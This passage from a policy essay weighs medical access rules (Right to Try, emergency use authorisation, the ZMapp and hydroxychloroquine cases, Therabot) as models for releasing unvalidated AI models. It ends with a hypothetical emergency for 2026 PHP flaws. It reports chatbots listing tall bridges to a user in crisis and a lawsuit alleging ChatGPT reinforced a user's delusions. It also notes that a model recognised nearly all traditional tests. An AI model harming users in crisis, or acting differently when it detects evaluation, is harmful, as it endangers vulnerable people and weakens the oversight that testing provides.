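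Few companies have used Right to Try. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 through 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The FDA does not publish the number of patients. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence. In a survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

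Removing the FDA's veto changed little, which suggests that regulators were not the main obstacle to compassionate use. The FDA was already allowing about 99% of single-patient requests, and companies could still refuse. Large drug companies also have little reason to avoid a regulator whose approval they will need later. The law may have helped indirectly by making expanded access better known, as Bateman-House and Jeffrey Singer, a doctor who supported the Act, told FactCheck.org.

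Some politicians want to widen access further. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a federal bill that would cover individualised treatments for severely debilitating diseases as well as life-threatening ones, but only if no approved options remain. Montana has gone further and, since July 2026, has let companies offer experimental treatments to patients without a terminal diagnosis, according to *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (MATR, 2026). An exception for dying patients can evidently become a more general permission within a few years.

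### Abigail Alliance and the right to take the risk

Before Congress acted, a patient group called the Abigail Alliance had argued that the Constitution already gave patients access. The group was named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer in 2001 after failing to obtain experimental drugs. It claimed that terminally ill, mentally competent adults with no approved alternative had a right to take drugs that had passed phase 1, as quoted in Bioethics Today's *Setback for terminally ill patients seeking experimental drugs*.

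A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the claim in 2006. The full court rejected it by eight votes to two in August 2007, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reported. Judge Griffith (2007), writing for the majority, found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". According to SCOTUSblog, the court therefore asked only whether the FDA's policy had a rational basis, and it upheld the policy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

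The Alliance had compared taking an experimental drug to self-defence. California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* quotes Griffith's reply that self-defence does not include a right "to assume any level of risk" regardless of scientific judgement. He added that a toxic drug can hasten a dying patient's death. His answer seems fair, because someone who shoots an attacker usually has good reason to think it will stop the attack, whereas most drugs that pass phase 1 later turn out not to work well enough for approval.

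The ruling left Congress and the FDA free to permit access but did not require them to. The lack of an alternative can justify an exception without giving anyone a right to one. By the same reasoning, a hospital that could find flaws in its software only with an unreleased AI model would have a strong case for access, but no automatic right to it.

### European rules and the Declaration of Helsinki

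The European Union's 2004 medicines regulation lets member states run compassionate use programmes for groups of patients. The patients must have a life-threatening, chronically debilitating or seriously debilitating disease that no authorised medicine can treat satisfactorily. The drug must be in clinical trials or under review for approval. The European Medicines Agency can recommend who should receive it and on what conditions, but national authorities decide. The US rules for intermediate-size patient groups are looser in one respect, because they can cover a drug that nobody is developing, for instance because the disease is too rare for a trial.

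Doctors also have an international ethical standard, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). Its paragraph on unproven interventions applies when approved options are inadequate or ineffective for an individual patient who cannot join a trial. The doctor must seek expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, obtain consent, and record and share data where appropriate. The treatment should afterwards become the subject of research. The 2024 revision added that nobody may use such treatment to bypass the protections for research participants.

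The Right to Try Act, by contrast, bars the FDA from using a patient's outcome to delay or count against a drug's approval, unless the outcome is critical to judging safety or the company asks the agency to use it. The FDA reports that it has not used outcomes on either ground for any of the 21 drugs. An AI rule modelled on the Act would let a developer release an unvalidated model to people in need and then keep most of what went wrong out of the next safety decision.

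### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Two cases show why it matters to learn from such treatment. In the late 1980s, American cancer doctors began giving women with advanced breast cancer doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy their bone marrow. They then returned marrow or blood stem cells collected from each woman beforehand. Early studies without proper comparison groups looked promising. The doctors did not need expanded access, because the FDA had already approved the drugs and does not regulate how doctors combine them.

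Insurers that called the treatment experimental risked being sued. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to pay for it. *False Hope* (2007), a history by Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues, estimates that more than 30,000 women received the treatment before trials found that it did not work. It was also dangerous. Antman and colleagues reported in 1997 that 22% of breast cancer patients who had transplants in 1989 died within 100 days. By 1995 the rate had fallen to 5%.

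The main American trial of transplants in women whose cancer had spread took seven years to enrol 553 patients. Of these, 199 responded to initial chemotherapy, agreed to continue, and were randomly assigned to a transplant or ordinary chemotherapy. Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in 2000 that 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the chemotherapy group were alive after three years. In 2011, Berry and colleagues pooled six trials with 866 such women and found that transplants delayed the growth of the cancer but did not significantly lengthen life. The most favourable results had come from Werner Bezwoda, a South African oncologist who admitted in 2000 to misrepresenting them.

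These women had a fatal disease and no satisfactory alternative, and most presumably agreed to the treatment willingly. A rule based only on severity, alternatives and consent would have allowed it. The practice would most clearly have failed the FDA's criterion on trials. Women could get a transplant without joining a trial, where they had an even chance of receiving ordinary chemotherapy instead, so the trials filled slowly while the number of transplants grew.

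### ZMapp and Ebola

ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, had cured monkeys of Ebola but had never been tested in a human trial when a large outbreak struck West Africa in 2014. Doctors gave it to two American aid workers that summer. In August, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that it was ethical to offer unproven treatments in the outbreak, subject to conditions such as consent and data sharing.

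WHO developed this advice into a framework for "monitored emergency use", published in full in 2016. The framework applies when no proven treatment exists and researchers cannot start a trial immediately. The treatment must have some evidence of safety and benefit, at least from animal or laboratory studies. A scientific committee, the national authorities and an ethics committee must support its use, and patients must consent. Doctors need the resources to keep risks low, and they must monitor the results and share them quickly.

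Seven people received ZMapp before supplies ran out in 2014, and two of them died. This is weak evidence that the drug worked. Ebola often kills half its victims, and if each patient had a 50% chance of dying without the drug, two or fewer of the seven would die about 23% of the time by luck alone. Several of the seven also had far better hospital care than most Ebola patients.

A small trial in 2015 was again encouraging but inconclusive. Of the 36 patients given ZMapp and standard care, 8 died, compared with 13 of the 35 given standard care alone. Researchers then compared four drugs in the PALM trial, which enrolled 681 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. Within 28 days, 50% of the patients on ZMapp and 53% of those on remdesivir had died, compared with 35% on the antibody mAb114 and 34% on the antibody mixture REGN-EB3.

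The PALM trial had no untreated group, so it did not establish that ZMapp was useless. But if doctors had settled on ZMapp because it seemed to work in 2014, about 15 more patients in every hundred would have died than with either of the better drugs. Doctors learned this because the emergency permission was temporary and researchers started trials as soon as they could. Scarcity also helped by limiting how many patients could receive ZMapp. An AI model can reach millions of users in a week, so its developer would have to limit access deliberately.

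### The same criteria for an AI model

A compassionate use request is for a specific patient with a specific disease. A hospital group trying to expel intruders from its network could be as specific about its need, which might be as serious. A developer that wants to open a model to the public could not show such a need, because most users would want help with essays or code. If a few users need the model desperately, that is a reason to give it to them rather than to the public.

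One problem with the criterion on alternatives is who should certify that there are none. In medicine this is usually a doctor with no financial stake in the drug. AI has no equivalent profession, so the certificate would probably come from the customer or the developer, both of whom want the model released. Another problem is deciding which options should count as alternatives, especially for models that can find flaws in software.

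The analogy is weakest at the balancing step. Let b be the benefit a user expects, u the risk to the user and o the risk to everyone else. A competent adult can reasonably accept a treatment when b > u. If others are also in danger, the benefit must exceed both risks, so b > u + o, and the user's consent does not reduce o. With a benefit of 10, a risk to the user of 2 and a risk to others of 30, the user would accept, but the release would be unjustified. For most drugs o is close to zero, but for a frontier model that might help someone make a weapon, o may be nearly all of the risk.

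Some medical treatments could harm people other than the patient. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into David Bennett, a dying man who did not qualify for a human heart, after the FDA allowed the operation under expanded access. Doctors worry that such transplants could bring animal viruses into the human population, so US guidelines call for lifelong monitoring of recipients and advice for their close contacts. Bennett died two months after the surgery. Researchers found a pig virus in the heart, but there was no sign that it had infected anyone else.

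A risk to others need not rule out compassionate use if someone can monitor and contain the danger. Doctors can monitor a known patient, and a developer can similarly monitor vetted users, but not people who have downloaded the weights. Weights also don't run out as a dose of a drug does. Compassionate use is therefore a poor argument for publishing an unvalidated model's weights, even if some users badly need the model.

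The criterion on trials applies well to AI models. A developer that is already earning money from a model has less reason to finish testing it, just as women who could get a transplant had less reason to join a trial. Expanded access for one patient normally covers a single course of treatment, after which the doctor or company must send the FDA a summary of the results. A similar permission for an AI model could expire after 90 days unless the developer had reported what users did with the model, what went wrong and how its tests were progressing.

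### A therapy chatbot for someone with no therapist

The analogy is strongest when the user bears most of the risk and no human help is available. For example, a woman with severe depression might live far from any therapist and face a six-month wait for an appointment. A company offers her a chatbot that nobody has validated as a treatment. Her condition is serious, she can read a warning and decide for herself, and her use of the chatbot is unlikely to endanger strangers.

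There is some evidence that it could help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to it for four weeks, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Users with depression reported an average 51% fall in symptoms, significantly more than the waiting-list group. The waiting list is the right comparator for this woman because she cannot see a therapist, though it would be a weak one for someone who could.

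During the trial, researchers monitored the conversations, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written. If the company offered her Therabot without staff to step in, the trial would be only partial evidence that it was safe for her.

Other chatbots did badly without supervision. Moore and colleagues (2025) tested how several responded to signs of a crisis. When a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, some of the chatbots listed them. Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better, but even a low failure rate can affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

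Consent is also less reliable here than it first appears. Depression can make people indifferent to danger, someone in a psychotic episode may believe whatever the chatbot tells them, and many users are children. Other people can be at risk too. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

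Regulators disagree about what to do. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed professionals may still use AI for support tasks. The law makes no exception for people who cannot find a therapist. The FDA has considered a more gradual approach. By November 2025 it had authorised no mental health device based on generative AI. That month it asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and how the risks would change if the company sold it without a prescription or offered it to children. The American Psychological Association also warned in November that chatbots and wellness apps should not replace care from a qualified professional. This is sensible advice for people who can get such care, but it is less useful to those who cannot.

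Under the expanded access criteria, the woman on the waiting list would have a good case for a limited programme. A doctor would first have to check whether something better was available, such as medication, a telephone service or an app with stronger evidence. The company would need staff to watch for emergencies, and it would have to report its results and keep its trials going. Her access would end, or at least come up for review, when a therapist had room for her. None of this would justify releasing a frontier model to the public. Therabot ran on open models well behind the frontier, so a company could probably meet her need with a much less capable system.

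A ban could also leave her worse off. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mostly gave prewritten answers, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Meanwhile, anyone could discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot whose maker did not market it as a treatment. FDA regulation depends largely on what a company says its product is for, and the agency's policy on wellness products, revised in January 2026, still exempts low-risk products that make no medical claims. If regulators apply a necessity test only to products sold as therapy, people with no therapist will probably turn to general-purpose chatbots that never had to pass it.

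## Emergency authorisation: temporary permission during a declared crisis

Emergency use authorisation is temporary official permission to use an unapproved product during a declared emergency. Unlike compassionate use, which is for a patient who has run out of options, it responds to a danger to a whole population and can bring an unapproved product to millions of people within weeks. Congress created this power in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. According to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history of the power, legislators were thinking of bioterrorism rather than a natural pandemic.

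### From declaration to revocation

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, an official must identify a danger before anyone considers a product. The health secretary can identify a public health emergency. The secretary of homeland security can identify a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and the secretary of defense can identify a similar risk to American forces. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough, as is an official finding that a particular agent is a material threat to the country. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations, and must promptly publish the declaration.

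The FDA, which uses the secretary's power over individual products, may then authorise one if it concludes that:

- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against that disease;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

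"May be effective" is a low standard. For ordinary approval, a company has to show in well-controlled trials that its drug works. In an emergency, the FDA considers whatever evidence is available, which may not include such trials. A drug with good laboratory results and a plausible mechanism can meet the standard, so the FDA has to screen out most of the bad products when it compares benefits and risks.

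The criterion on alternatives is weaker than it looks because it counts only approved products. In December 2020 the FDA authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine a week after Pfizer-BioNTech's, which was not an approved alternative because it too had only an emergency authorisation. This made sense while doses were scarce. But a similar rule for AI would let through one unvalidated model after another, because no unvalidated model could count as an alternative to the next, even if the earlier model was much safer. A necessity test for releases should count every safer option that would work, whatever its official status.

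An authorisation comes with conditions. As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must ensure that doctors and patients know the product is unapproved, what its main risks are and how much about it is unknown. Patients must also know that they can refuse it. Manufacturers have to keep records, and someone has to monitor and report harmful effects. The FDA may also restrict who distributes the product and who receives it.

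Sherkow (2022), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and the Public Health*, compares these authorisations to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products on real customers within limits and report the results to a regulator. The comparison is a little generous, because the law obliges the FDA to require monitoring for harm but only permits it to require data on whether the product works.

The FDA must review each authorisation periodically. It may revoke one when the emergency is over, when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when public health otherwise requires it. Doctors can continue treating patients who have already started. The statute leaves all these decisions to the agencies' discretion, so they are very hard to challenge in court.

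Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception let the company judge whether there was an emergency, whereas under emergency authorisation a cabinet member declares the emergency and a specialist agency judges the product. But these officials answer to the same president and can be wrong about the danger. In 1976, before this power existed, the US government vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. FDLI recounts that President Ford, who was running for re-election, reportedly pushed for speed, and that reports then linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

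### Drugs, tests and vaccines in the pandemic

Health secretary Alex Azar declared in February 2020 that COVID-19 justified emergency authorisation of diagnostic tests, and declarations for other products followed. On 28 March, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine, nine days after President Trump had praised them at a press briefing. The evidence was mainly laboratory studies and small, poorly controlled studies of patients.

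The FDA later defended the decision at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the agency's drug centre, said that patients were dying in hospitals and that there was no standard treatment. The authorisation was also limited to certain hospitalised patients who could not join a trial.

That restriction protected the research that determined whether hydroxychloroquine worked. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 27% of the 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The researchers announced on 5 June that the drug did not help, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine, an approved malaria drug, on their own judgement, so the authorisation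 probably did more harm by endorsing the drug than by permitting its use.

By August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans had received convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered, through an expanded access programme. The programme had no untreated group, so the FDA had to rely largely on comparing patients whose plasma contained more antibodies with patients whose plasma contained fewer. It authorised plasma on the eve of the Republican National Convention. The RECOVERY trial then assigned more than 11,000 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died. Doctors learned more about whether plasma worked from this trial than from the access programme, which had six times as many patients. The FDA narrowed the authorisation in 2021 but did not revoke it.

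The FDA went further with antibody tests, which show whether somebody has had the virus. In March 2020 it let companies sell them without FDA review, provided they checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device centre, told the workshop that poor tests entered the market and had to be removed, while some officials promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy. The FDA began to require applications from manufacturers in May, and in July it ended an "umbrella" authorisation that had covered a whole category of antibody tests.

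Even a fairly accurate test could mislead people. Suppose that 5% of a town has had the virus, and a test detects 90% of past infections and gives a negative result to 95% of people who were never infected. Among 1,000 people, 50 have been infected and 45 of them test positive. Of the other 950, about 48 also test positive, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. A person who wrongly believes she is immune may infect people who never took the test, which makes a bad test a closer parallel to a frontier model than most drugs are.

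Shuren concluded that tests should not enter the market "sight unseen". South Korea found a better way to move fast. It invested in tests before the pandemic, accepted applications for only one month and checked the tests' performance centrally. Such preparation costs little compared with an emergency and removes much of the pressure to skip the review.

The FDA took far more care over vaccines. By October 2020 it had announced that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases, and that it wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. The results were much better than that:

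| Vaccine | Authorised | People in the main trial | Reduction in symptomatic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 11 December 2020 | About 43,000 | 95% |
| Moderna | 18 December 2020 | About 30,000 | 94% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 27 February 2021 | About 44,000 | 67% (moderate to severe cases) |

Peter Marks, who ran the centre responsible for vaccines, described the standard as "clear and compelling efficacy in large well-designed phase 3 trials". The statute does not require this, and it uses the same words, "may be effective", for vaccines and for drugs given to dying patients.

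The FDA demanded more for vaccines because most recipients would be healthy. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death but seriously harms 1% of those who take it. Among 1,000 hospital patients with a 25% risk of dying, it saves 125 lives and seriously harms 10 people. Among 2,000 healthy people with a 0.1% risk, it saves one life and seriously harms 20 people. A product therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety when most recipients have little need for it. Opening a frontier model to the public resembles vaccination in this respect, because most users would manage well enough without it.

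Even large trials miss rare harms. In April 2021 US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six recipients developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so a trial of 44,000 people would very probably have included no such case. Use resumed ten days later with a warning, and the FDA restricted the vaccine in 2022. Monitoring detected the problem because doctors knew who had received the vaccine and reported what happened to them.

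Political pressure does not by itself explain the bad decisions, because the FDA also faced it over a good one. FDLI describes how Trump pressed officials to authorise hydroxychloroquine, which was a bad decision. It also recounts an allegation that the White House chief of staff demanded the FDA commissioner's resignation unless he authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that same day. There was no standard to hold the agency to on hydroxychloroquine, but for the vaccine the FDA had published its standard before it saw the results. A large randomised trial had met that standard, and outside advisers had discussed the data in public. The pressure could change the date of the vaccine's authorisation by a day or two, but not the evidence.

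A published standard matters more when a regulator receives many applications. By October 2021, the FDA's device centre had received more than 7,100 applications and preliminary requests and had authorised 1,749 devices.

### When the emergency ended

The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended on 11 May 2023. The emergency authorisations continued because they depended on the separate declarations under the drug statute, which the health secretary left in force. In August 2025, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the government had rescinded the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines. Ordinary approvals covered many people by then, but the change left Pfizer's vaccine without permission for children under five.

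Under the original law, a declaration lapsed after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit in 2013. Now, if an authorisation lasts more than a year, the secretary only has to write to the manufacturer, explaining what is preventing approval and what each of them must do about it. This prevents a useful product from losing its authorisation because somebody forgot to renew the declaration. It also means an authorisation continues by default, so an official who wants to end it has to act and take the blame.

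A developer in the same position would have customers who depended on its model, and withdrawing it would become harder every month. A fixed end date would put the burden on the developer to show why access should continue.

The shield from lawsuits would also transfer badly to AI. In 2005 Congress largely protected manufacturers of emergency products from injury claims, because companies might otherwise refuse to supply the products. An AI developer already wants to release its model, so it needs no such encouragement. Protecting it would leave strangers to bear the harm from an attack that the model made possible.

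### AI tools for COVID-19 patients

Some of the AI that hospitals used during the pandemic went through emergency authorisation. By June 2020 the FDA had authorised CLEWICU, software that analyses intensive-care patients' records to estimate who is likely to develop respiratory failure or unstable circulation. The authorisation was specifically for use as an aid to hospital staff. Early in 2021 the FDA used its ordinary route to clear the software for predicting unstable circulation. Temporary permission should end with a proper review of a defined claim, as it did here.

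The Epic Deterioration Index, a much more widely used tool, had no authorisation. It scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to get worse. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built it before the pandemic, and many hospitals already had it in their systems. The health news site STAT reported in April 2020 that dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients before anyone had established that it worked for such patients.

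Singh and colleagues later tested the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. In a random pair of patients, one who deteriorated and one who did not, the one who deteriorated had the higher score about 79% of the time. This is much better than chance, but a threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms missed more than half of the patients who got worse.

The index also had a simple alternative. In 2024 Edelson and colleagues compared six warning scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays, mostly of patients without COVID-19. Epic's index did slightly worse than the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out from routine measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. So hospitals that adopted the index in 2020 because they thought they had nothing better may have been wrong. A necessity test would at least have required them to compare the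 two.

Better evidence came from how the index was used at Stanford, where Gallo and colleagues studied a system in which a high score led doctors and nurses to discuss the patient together. Among patients near the threshold, those just above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to need emergency care or intensive care, or to die. This suggests that a moderately accurate tool can help if it prompts useful discussion among staff, though the estimate is imprecise and comes from one hospital.

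Most other COVID-19 models were far worse. Wynants and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* and kept it updated. The last version assessed 606 models, or tests of models, for predicting who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. It rated 545 at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. Common faults included using small samples and not testing the model on new patients. One of the more trustworthy tools, the 4C Mortality Score, adds up points for eight ordinary measurements.

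Roberts and colleagues examined models that read chest X-rays and scans. None of the 62 papers they studied in detail described a model fit for use in hospitals. Some researchers had trained their models on scans of adults with COVID-19 and of young children without it, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

Most of these models probably never reached a patient, so they wasted effort more than they caused harm. But many had reported excellent accuracy, and a large number could have passed if a regulator had applied the "may be effective" standard to the developers' reported results. Even in an emergency, evidence that a developer collected in a hurry needs an independent check on fresh data.

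### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a temporary permission written specifically for AI. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or help run an electricity grid. The provider of such a system must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements.

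Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority permit a specific high-risk system before that assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. Permission lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request permission during or after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

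Article 46 is stricter than an American emergency authorisation in one important way, because the authority must conclude that the system meets the act's requirements. The article postpones the assessment procedure without lowering the standard. Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object. Article 46 is looser in another way, because nobody has to show that no alternative exists. A police force could obtain permission for an unassessed system even if an assessed one would meet its needs.

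The act's main high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, Article 46 would have nothing to waive until the rules took effect.

Article 46 does not cover general-purpose models. Their developers have separate duties, including risk evaluations for the most advanced models, but they do not need a conformity assessment before release, so an authority has nothing to waive. A company that built a high-risk system on a frontier model could ask for permission for that system. A tool like CLEWICU would instead fall under the emergency clause in the EU's law on medical devices. A tool for finding software flaws would usually fall outside Article 46 as well, because the act's preamble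 says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

An emergency exception matters only if there is a rule to exempt someone from. When the next case arose, American law did not require approval for frontier models either, so the test below assumes that an unvalidated model would otherwise need approval before deployment.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

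About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security firm Calif found two flaws in PHP with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the flaws let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server that uses PHP. OpenAI had paid for the audit. A Google team found the same flaws independently some weeks later.

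The maintainers spent the following weeks privately getting repairs to the largest web hosts. On 20 October they warned the public, and on the afternoon of the 21st they released the fix. Governments took websites offline while they waited for it. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, counts 32 British government services taken offline, most as a precaution.

The feared wave of attacks did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to the private repairs and to some luck, in that the flaws were hard to exploit. But Amazon had detected some exploitation before the public release, and many servers were still unrepaired at the end of October.

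Suppose a developer had an unreleased, unvalidated model that was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and repairing flaws, and applied for emergency authorisation to give it to defenders.

An emergency could be defined as a software flaw that an attacker can exploit without a password, in software that runs on a large share of the world's servers, when most users cannot yet install a fix. "A serious software flaw" would be too broad a definition, because somebody finds one nearly every day. The PHP flaw met all three conditions from August to 21 October. Another flaw that the maintainers announced on 23 October would not have qualified. According to The Hacker News (2026), it affected only applications with an unusual configuration, and the maintainers saw no need for an emergency fix.

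The FDA's statute requires a public declaration, which in a software crisis could alert attackers. Medicine doesn't have this problem because a virus can't react to an announcement. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes a researcher who said attackers were already listing servers that ran PHP, so that they could compare the old code with the new as soon as the fix came out. A public declaration in August would have started attackers' efforts two months earlier. A declaration on 20 October would have left less than a day to authorise the model, deliver it and use it before the fix came out.

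The declaration would therefore have to be secret at first, which would remove the public scrutiny that helped with vaccines. A small panel from outside the government could read it instead, and the government could publish it along with the fix. Or officials could authorise a class of work in advance, such as repairs to widely used web software, and let named maintainers use the permission when they needed it.

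The developer should not be the one to declare the emergency. OpenAI called the PHP flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", and it may well be right. But it had funded the audit and sells the models, and in *The Defender's Window* its president, Greg Brockman, was already urging organisations to act quickly. Every flaw that a model finds is an argument for releasing a better one, so a developer with this power would always have a reason to declare an emergency.

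A national cybersecurity agency is a better candidate to declare the emergency. In the United States, CISA can already order federal civilian agencies to fix a dangerous flaw before it knows of any attack, as it did with Microsoft Exchange in 2025. It could leave the decision about the model to a separate body that tests AI, just as the health secretary declares an emergency and leaves the decision about a product to the FDA.

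But national agencies disagree. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, told organisations that could not patch to consider going offline (Stanciuc, *EU cybersecurity team says unpatched PHP sites may need to go offline*, 2026). NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* gave British organisations similar advice. The Netherlands took down DigiD, the login for its public services, while many other countries reacted less drastically (MoveTheNeedle.news, *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns*, 2026). In December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). PHP is used worldwide, so if one government made the declaration, it should not repeat what the US government did with Mythos 5 in June and limit the model to its own organisations.

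**Whether the model would meet the criteria.** The danger was serious, and a strong coding model would almost by definition meet the "may be effective" standard. The application would probably fail the criterion on alternatives. Calif said that it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. On any sensible reading, GPT-5.6 Sol was a less dangerous alternative to a new release, since attackers could already use it. It might not count as an alternative under the FDA's literal wording, however, because nobody had approved it as safe.

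The developer could argue that its model would do something Sol could not, such as repair the old versions of PHP that the maintainers no longer fix. According to Greig's article, about half of all PHP websites run these versions. But the obstacle is mostly that nobody looks after those sites. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, which argues for giving defenders wider access to powerful models, similarly says that reports of flaws do not protect anyone until people check them, write a repair and install it. The PHP maintainers were short of money and people. Paying more engineers might have helped more, without exposing anyone to a new model.

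A stronger application would concern related flaws. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported one on 23 November that reopened a route the October fix was supposed to close. If the new model could have found this flaw in August and public models could not, a short authorisation for PHP's maintainers would have been valuable. The developer could test this by giving the new model and a public one the same old code with flaws that people have since discovered, and comparing what each finds.

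**When permission would end.** The possible end points are far apart:

| Permission ends when | Date in the PHP case |
|---|---|
| The maintainers publish a fix | 21 October |
| The immediate danger of mass attacks has passed | Perhaps the end of October |
| Nobody is finding closely related flaws | Not before 23 November |
| No vulnerable server remains | Probably never |

The last condition would make an emergency permission permanent, because some servers will run old software for as long as they work. Ending permission when the fix is published is simple but risky, because attackers study the fix to find the flaw, and the days after publication can be the most dangerous. A reasonable rule would end access 30 days after the fix unless the agency made a new finding. In the PHP case, access would have ended on 20 November, three days before the related flaw was reported. The agency would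 then have had to decide whether the related flaw was a new emergency, with the October evidence available and the model switched off.

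## Research ethics: release as an experiment on the public

Even when there is no emergency, developers can argue for releasing a model before establishing that it is safe, because some of its risks can be learned only through use. OpenAI calls this approach "iterative deployment". In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company wrote that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". But a developer that releases a model partly to find out what it does is running something like an experiment on the people it exposes. Research ethics has strict rules about such experiments, some of which are necessity tests.

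### What only use can reveal

The developers' claim is partly true. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) explains that laboratory tests mostly look for abilities researchers already know about, under conditions that may differ from those in a school or an office. Nobody can measure an effect such as job losses by testing the model alone.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, but which it noticed while a limited group of staff were using a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This supports a narrow release better than a wide one, because OpenAI found these problems without giving the model to the public.

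Developers can get some of this knowledge without releasing the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's answer and having the new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI predicted in advance how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur, and it made similar predictions for related models in retrospect. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The models seemed unable to tell the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, while it recognised nearly all traditional tests.

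The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a more capable model differently from the old one. It also covers only what the model writes, so it cannot show what people do with the answers.

Finding rare failures takes many conversations. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in ten million. If 1,000 vetted users each have 20 conversations a day, they will have 1.8 million in 90 days, and the chance of seeing the failure at least once will be about 16%. If 100 million members of the public each have one conversation a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. A wide release would therefore reveal it quickly. That may be an acceptable way to find out that a model sometimes gives bad tax advice. But if the failure is a usable plan for a biological weapon, the developer might discover the risk only after somebody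 carried out the plan.

### Van de Poel's conditions

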